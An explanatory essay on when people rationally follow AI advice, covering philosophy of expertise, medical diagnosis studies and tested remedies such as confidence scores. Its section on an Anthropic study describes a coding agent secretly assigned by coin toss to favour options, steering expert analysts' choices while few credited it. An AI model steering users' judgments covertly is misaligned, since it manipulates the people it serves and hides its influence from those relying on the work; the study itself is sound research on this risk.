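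People often have trouble recognising AI advice. Readers in the legal experiment did only slightly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.59 (0.5 is chance), although everyone who talked to ChatGPT in the donation experiment knew it was an AI.

Whether the AI is less likely to be right depends on the task and the model. ChatGPT-3.5 made far more errors than the drug advice service in Hannover, but ChatGPT was more accurate than the lawyers in Vals AI's test. Where the AI is more accurate, the same reasoning would count against people who refuse its advice.

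People may also have no way of knowing that the AI is worse, in which case they are mistaken but not irrational. Most of the experiments gave participants no record of either adviser's accuracy, so the premise that they could have known is the hardest to establish. In the FCA's survey, most young investors knew that AI can be inaccurate, and 38% would still invest on its advice alone. This may not be careless, because investors can know that AI makes mistakes without knowing that another adviser makes fewer.

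When people are deciding what to believe, it is rational to prefer the advice more likely to be right. But researchers often asked participants which answer was more useful, clear or empathetic. A patient can reasonably find a chatbot's reply kinder and still follow the doctor's advice.

The charge of irrationality therefore applies only to people who follow an AI on a question where they have good evidence that another available adviser does better.

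### How a novice can judge an adviser

Someone who can't judge an answer has to judge the adviser instead. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), asked how a novice could choose between two experts who disagree. Goldman identified five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments that each expert gives, and how well each answers the other
- whether further experts agree
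- what people who assess experts think of them, as shown by credentials, for example
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

Some of this evidence is less useful when the adviser is a chatbot. Goldman doubted that smooth debating was a good guide to expertise, and a language model can write smoothly about almost anything. Agreement between experts is weak evidence unless they reached their views independently, so asking the same model ten times is a poor substitute for asking ten experts.

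A track record is usually better evidence, because a novice can often check a result that they couldn't have worked out. In Goldman's example, someone who knows no astronomy can still see whether a predicted eclipse happens. People could also check advice about a parking ticket by seeing whether the appeal succeeds, but they may never get such a check on advice about a moral dilemma.

But people don't always act on an adviser's track record. In an experiment by Landes and colleagues, participants trusted a chatbot less after it gave useless answers, but its later advice still influenced them about as much.

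A high blind rating is weak evidence that an answer is true, because readers also give high ratings to false answers that are well written. Lay readers in the study by Shekar and colleagues called 95% of the accurate AI answers valid and 87% of the less accurate ones. About 56% of the answers were accurate to begin with. Among those that a reader called valid, the share would be:

(0.56 × 0.95) / (0.56 × 0.95 + 0.44 × 0.87) = 0.58

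The reader's approval raises the chance that an answer is accurate by only two percentage points.

A person who has good reason to think an adviser is more reliable than they are must still decide what to do with their own opinion. In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), the philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues that an authority's judgment should replace one's own reasons instead of being added to them. If the authority is right more often, people who keep weighing its view against their own will sometimes overrule it, and will usually be wrong when they do. The worked example supports this when the overruling is random. Someone who always follows the AI gets 82 right, and someone who overrules it on a random fifth of the questions gets 78.6.

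Jennifer Lackey, another philosopher, objects that people who set aside all their own reasons can no longer notice when an authority says something outrageous. Lackey would treat an expert as an adviser whose opinion is strong evidence to weigh with everything else. Participants in Landes and colleagues' final experiment behaved more as Lackey recommends, since they moved away from advice justified by the claim that laptops become sentient.

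A defender of Zagzebski could reply that an absurd claim is a reason to doubt that the adviser is an authority. That reply seems right, but it only works if people keep enough of their own judgment to recognise absurdity. The two views also lead to the same conclusion in the worked example, where the AI is less reliable than the person on the rare questions. The AI isn't an authority for that person on those questions, so both views allow them to use their own answer.

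Lackey's approach seems safer for an ordinary user. Zagzebski's works well for someone who already knows the limits of the adviser's competence, but chatbot users rarely do.

### The accuracy of a model and of its users

Some of the strongest evidence for following AI comes from medicine. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system also described in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The system coordinates several AI agents that question a simulated patient, order tests and debate possible diagnoses. The researchers ran it with models from several companies and got the best results with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026).

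The hardest test used 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives these results:

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, with textbooks and online references for the physicians | 83% | 36% |
| Complex, without references for the physicians | 83% | 22% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

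A gap of 47 percentage points is too large to dismiss. In cases like these, someone choosing between MAI-DxO and one general physician should usually trust MAI-DxO. But hospitals normally send such cases to specialists or a team, and Microsoft included neither in the comparison. The simulation also didn't test whether patients would recover sooner.

In Microsoft's test, the AI decided what to ask, but people who consult a chatbot at home have to decide what to tell it and what to do with the reply. Bean and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked which conditions might be responsible and where to seek help. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all models from 2024. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

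When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group. The models alone were right about where to seek help 56.3% of the time, while their users were right less than 44.2% of the time. People often left out important details. The chatbots also tended to suggest several conditions, and people didn't reliably pick out the right one.

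These results are compatible with Microsoft's, because a model can diagnose very well from a full case file and still give poor help to someone who describes only half of their symptoms. Newer models may ask better questions, so the gap that Bean and colleagues found could have narrowed. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO themselves, which should give a better idea of how much accuracy is lost in conversation.

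Trust in an AI adviser is calibrated when it matches how often people end up with the right answer after describing the problem in their own words. Someone who relied on a chatbot because it scores 95% in tests would be trusting it too much if conversations like theirs led to the right answer only a third of the time.

### Fifty analysts and a coin toss

Unlike medical cases, which have a correct diagnosis, many professional decisions have several defensible answers. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, studied what happens when people make such decisions with an AI. Anthropic, their employer or sponsor, published the research in October 2026.

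In one study, 50 people experienced in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, evaluated an advice programme for farmers. Each worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.8. A fictional farming cooperative wanted to know whether to expand the programme or end it, and would expand it if it raised productivity by about 3 to 4%.

The analysts had to make four choices, each between two reasonable options. For example, they could measure productivity by yield per hectare or by yield per unit of operating cost, and could count every farm equally or give large farms more weight. A coin toss decided which option the agent would favour, and the analysts didn't know this. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, leave the data alone and change its mind if the data clearly supported the other option, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute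 folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the study.

The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Even those who had already taken a side switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed. Experience, education and trust in AI did not reliably change the agent's influence, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026).

The agent also favoured one of the two final recommendations at random. This had a smaller effect of 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). But each of the earlier choices could move the estimated benefit by several points, enough to put it on either side of the cooperative's threshold. In an exploratory analysis, the coin tosses for those four choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing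 the more common recommendation.

The standard definition of over-reliance requires a right answer, as Herdağdelen and colleagues point out, and these choices had none. By that definition, an analyst who takes the agent's reasonable option has not over-relied on it or made an error. But the cooperative believes it is paying for an expert's judgment, when a coin toss has settled much of the analysis.

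All participants knew from the start that they were working with an AI agent. When they later explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Just over half (52%) rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

This doesn't prove that the analysts had forgotten where the arguments came from. People who have to justify a statistical method usually give reasons for it, not the name of whoever suggested it. Someone who accepts another's argument can also fairly call the conclusion their own. Still, the results show that readers of such a report would be unlikely to notice the agent's influence. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) sensibly concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI doesn't reveal its full influence, as the trolley experiments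 also suggested.

The design probably exaggerates the agent's influence in one respect, because the researchers told the agent to argue for one side. But an agent may consistently favour certain options even without such instructions. When the researchers ran one without them, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If many teams used that agent, their analyses could agree because it made similar choices for each team, and readers could mistake the agreement for independent confirmation.

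Working with the agent may also have improved the analyses. Serious flaws appeared in 6% of those done with AI and 55% of those done without it, and the median times were 65 and 90 minutes. However, only 11 analysts worked without AI, and they had chosen to do so, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026). Some of the difference may therefore reflect differences between the two groups of analysts. If the agent caused most of it, an analyst who gave up the agent to protect their independence would lose more than they gained.

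Where a question has no agreed answer, researchers can compare advice with the user's own values. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) does this for everyday dilemmas. One AI adviser matches both the decision that a participant's values favour and the reasons for it, another matches only the decision, and a third matches only the reasons. Separating decisions from reasons also matters when analysing the results, because a person can accept a reasonable choice for reasons they would reject on reflection.

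### Remedies that researchers have tested

If an AI reported 90% confidence on routine questions and 50% on rare ones, people could judge how far to trust each answer, which they can't do from a source label alone. In the worked example, the person has a 65% chance of being right on their own, so they should follow the AI whenever its confidence is higher than that.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested such scores in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*. Participants predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Their trust became better calibrated, because they followed the AI more when it was more confident, but their decisions didn't become reliably more accurate. This can happen when people know no more than the AI about the cases where it is unsure. If the person in the worked example were right on only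 50% of rare questions, the best possible score would still be 82 even if they knew the AI's confidence.

Expressing an AI's uncertainty in words, as well as in numbers, can help people calibrate their trust. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI expressed uncertainty in the first person, participants agreed with its answers less and got more questions right. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that wasn't statistically significant. Both words and numbers will mislead people if the AI is confident about the questions it gets wrong.

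Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could present the best argument for each option. They didn't test this, but a University of Washington experiment called *Agentic Path Maps* tested a similar idea. According to Pipeline Mag's *Showing Users an Agent's Hidden Decisions Costs Effort* (2026), 48 novice analysts reviewed the results of a data-analysis agent. When they could also see alternative analyses, they deferred less to an extreme result. The effect was medium-sized (0.63, standardised). They also took about 138 seconds longer and found the work harder. Seeing nine alternatives had no clear advantage over seeing three.

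Human experts prepared those alternatives, so it is uncertain whether an agent could produce equally good ones. An agent that favours one option might also make a weak case for the other.

A smaller experiment by Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto used cards to point out choices that an agent had made without instructions. The 16 participants reported considering more alternatives, with a median rating of 6.0 instead of 4.0, but their rating of mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5.0. Five mentioned the novelty of the cards, so some of the extra attention might wear off.

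In 77% of decisions in Anthropic's study, the agent gave its opinion before the analyst had taken a position. It seems natural to ask for the user's view first instead. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried this in *To Trust or to Think*, where people chose ingredient swaps to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait for it or ask to see it. Taken together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away, but didn't remove it. Participants tended to like the most effective designs least.

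The analysts' 60% switching rate suggests that forming an opinion first gives limited protection against an agent that argues well. Asking people for their opinion first can also lead them to give it too much weight, as Yaniv often found. In the worked example, someone who stuck to their own answer on every question would get only 65 right.

All these checks take time, so it matters where people use them. At 138 seconds each, as in the Washington experiment, checking all 100 questions in the example would take nearly four hours. Checking only the 20 rare ones would take 46 minutes, but somebody would first have to test the AI well enough to know which questions those were.
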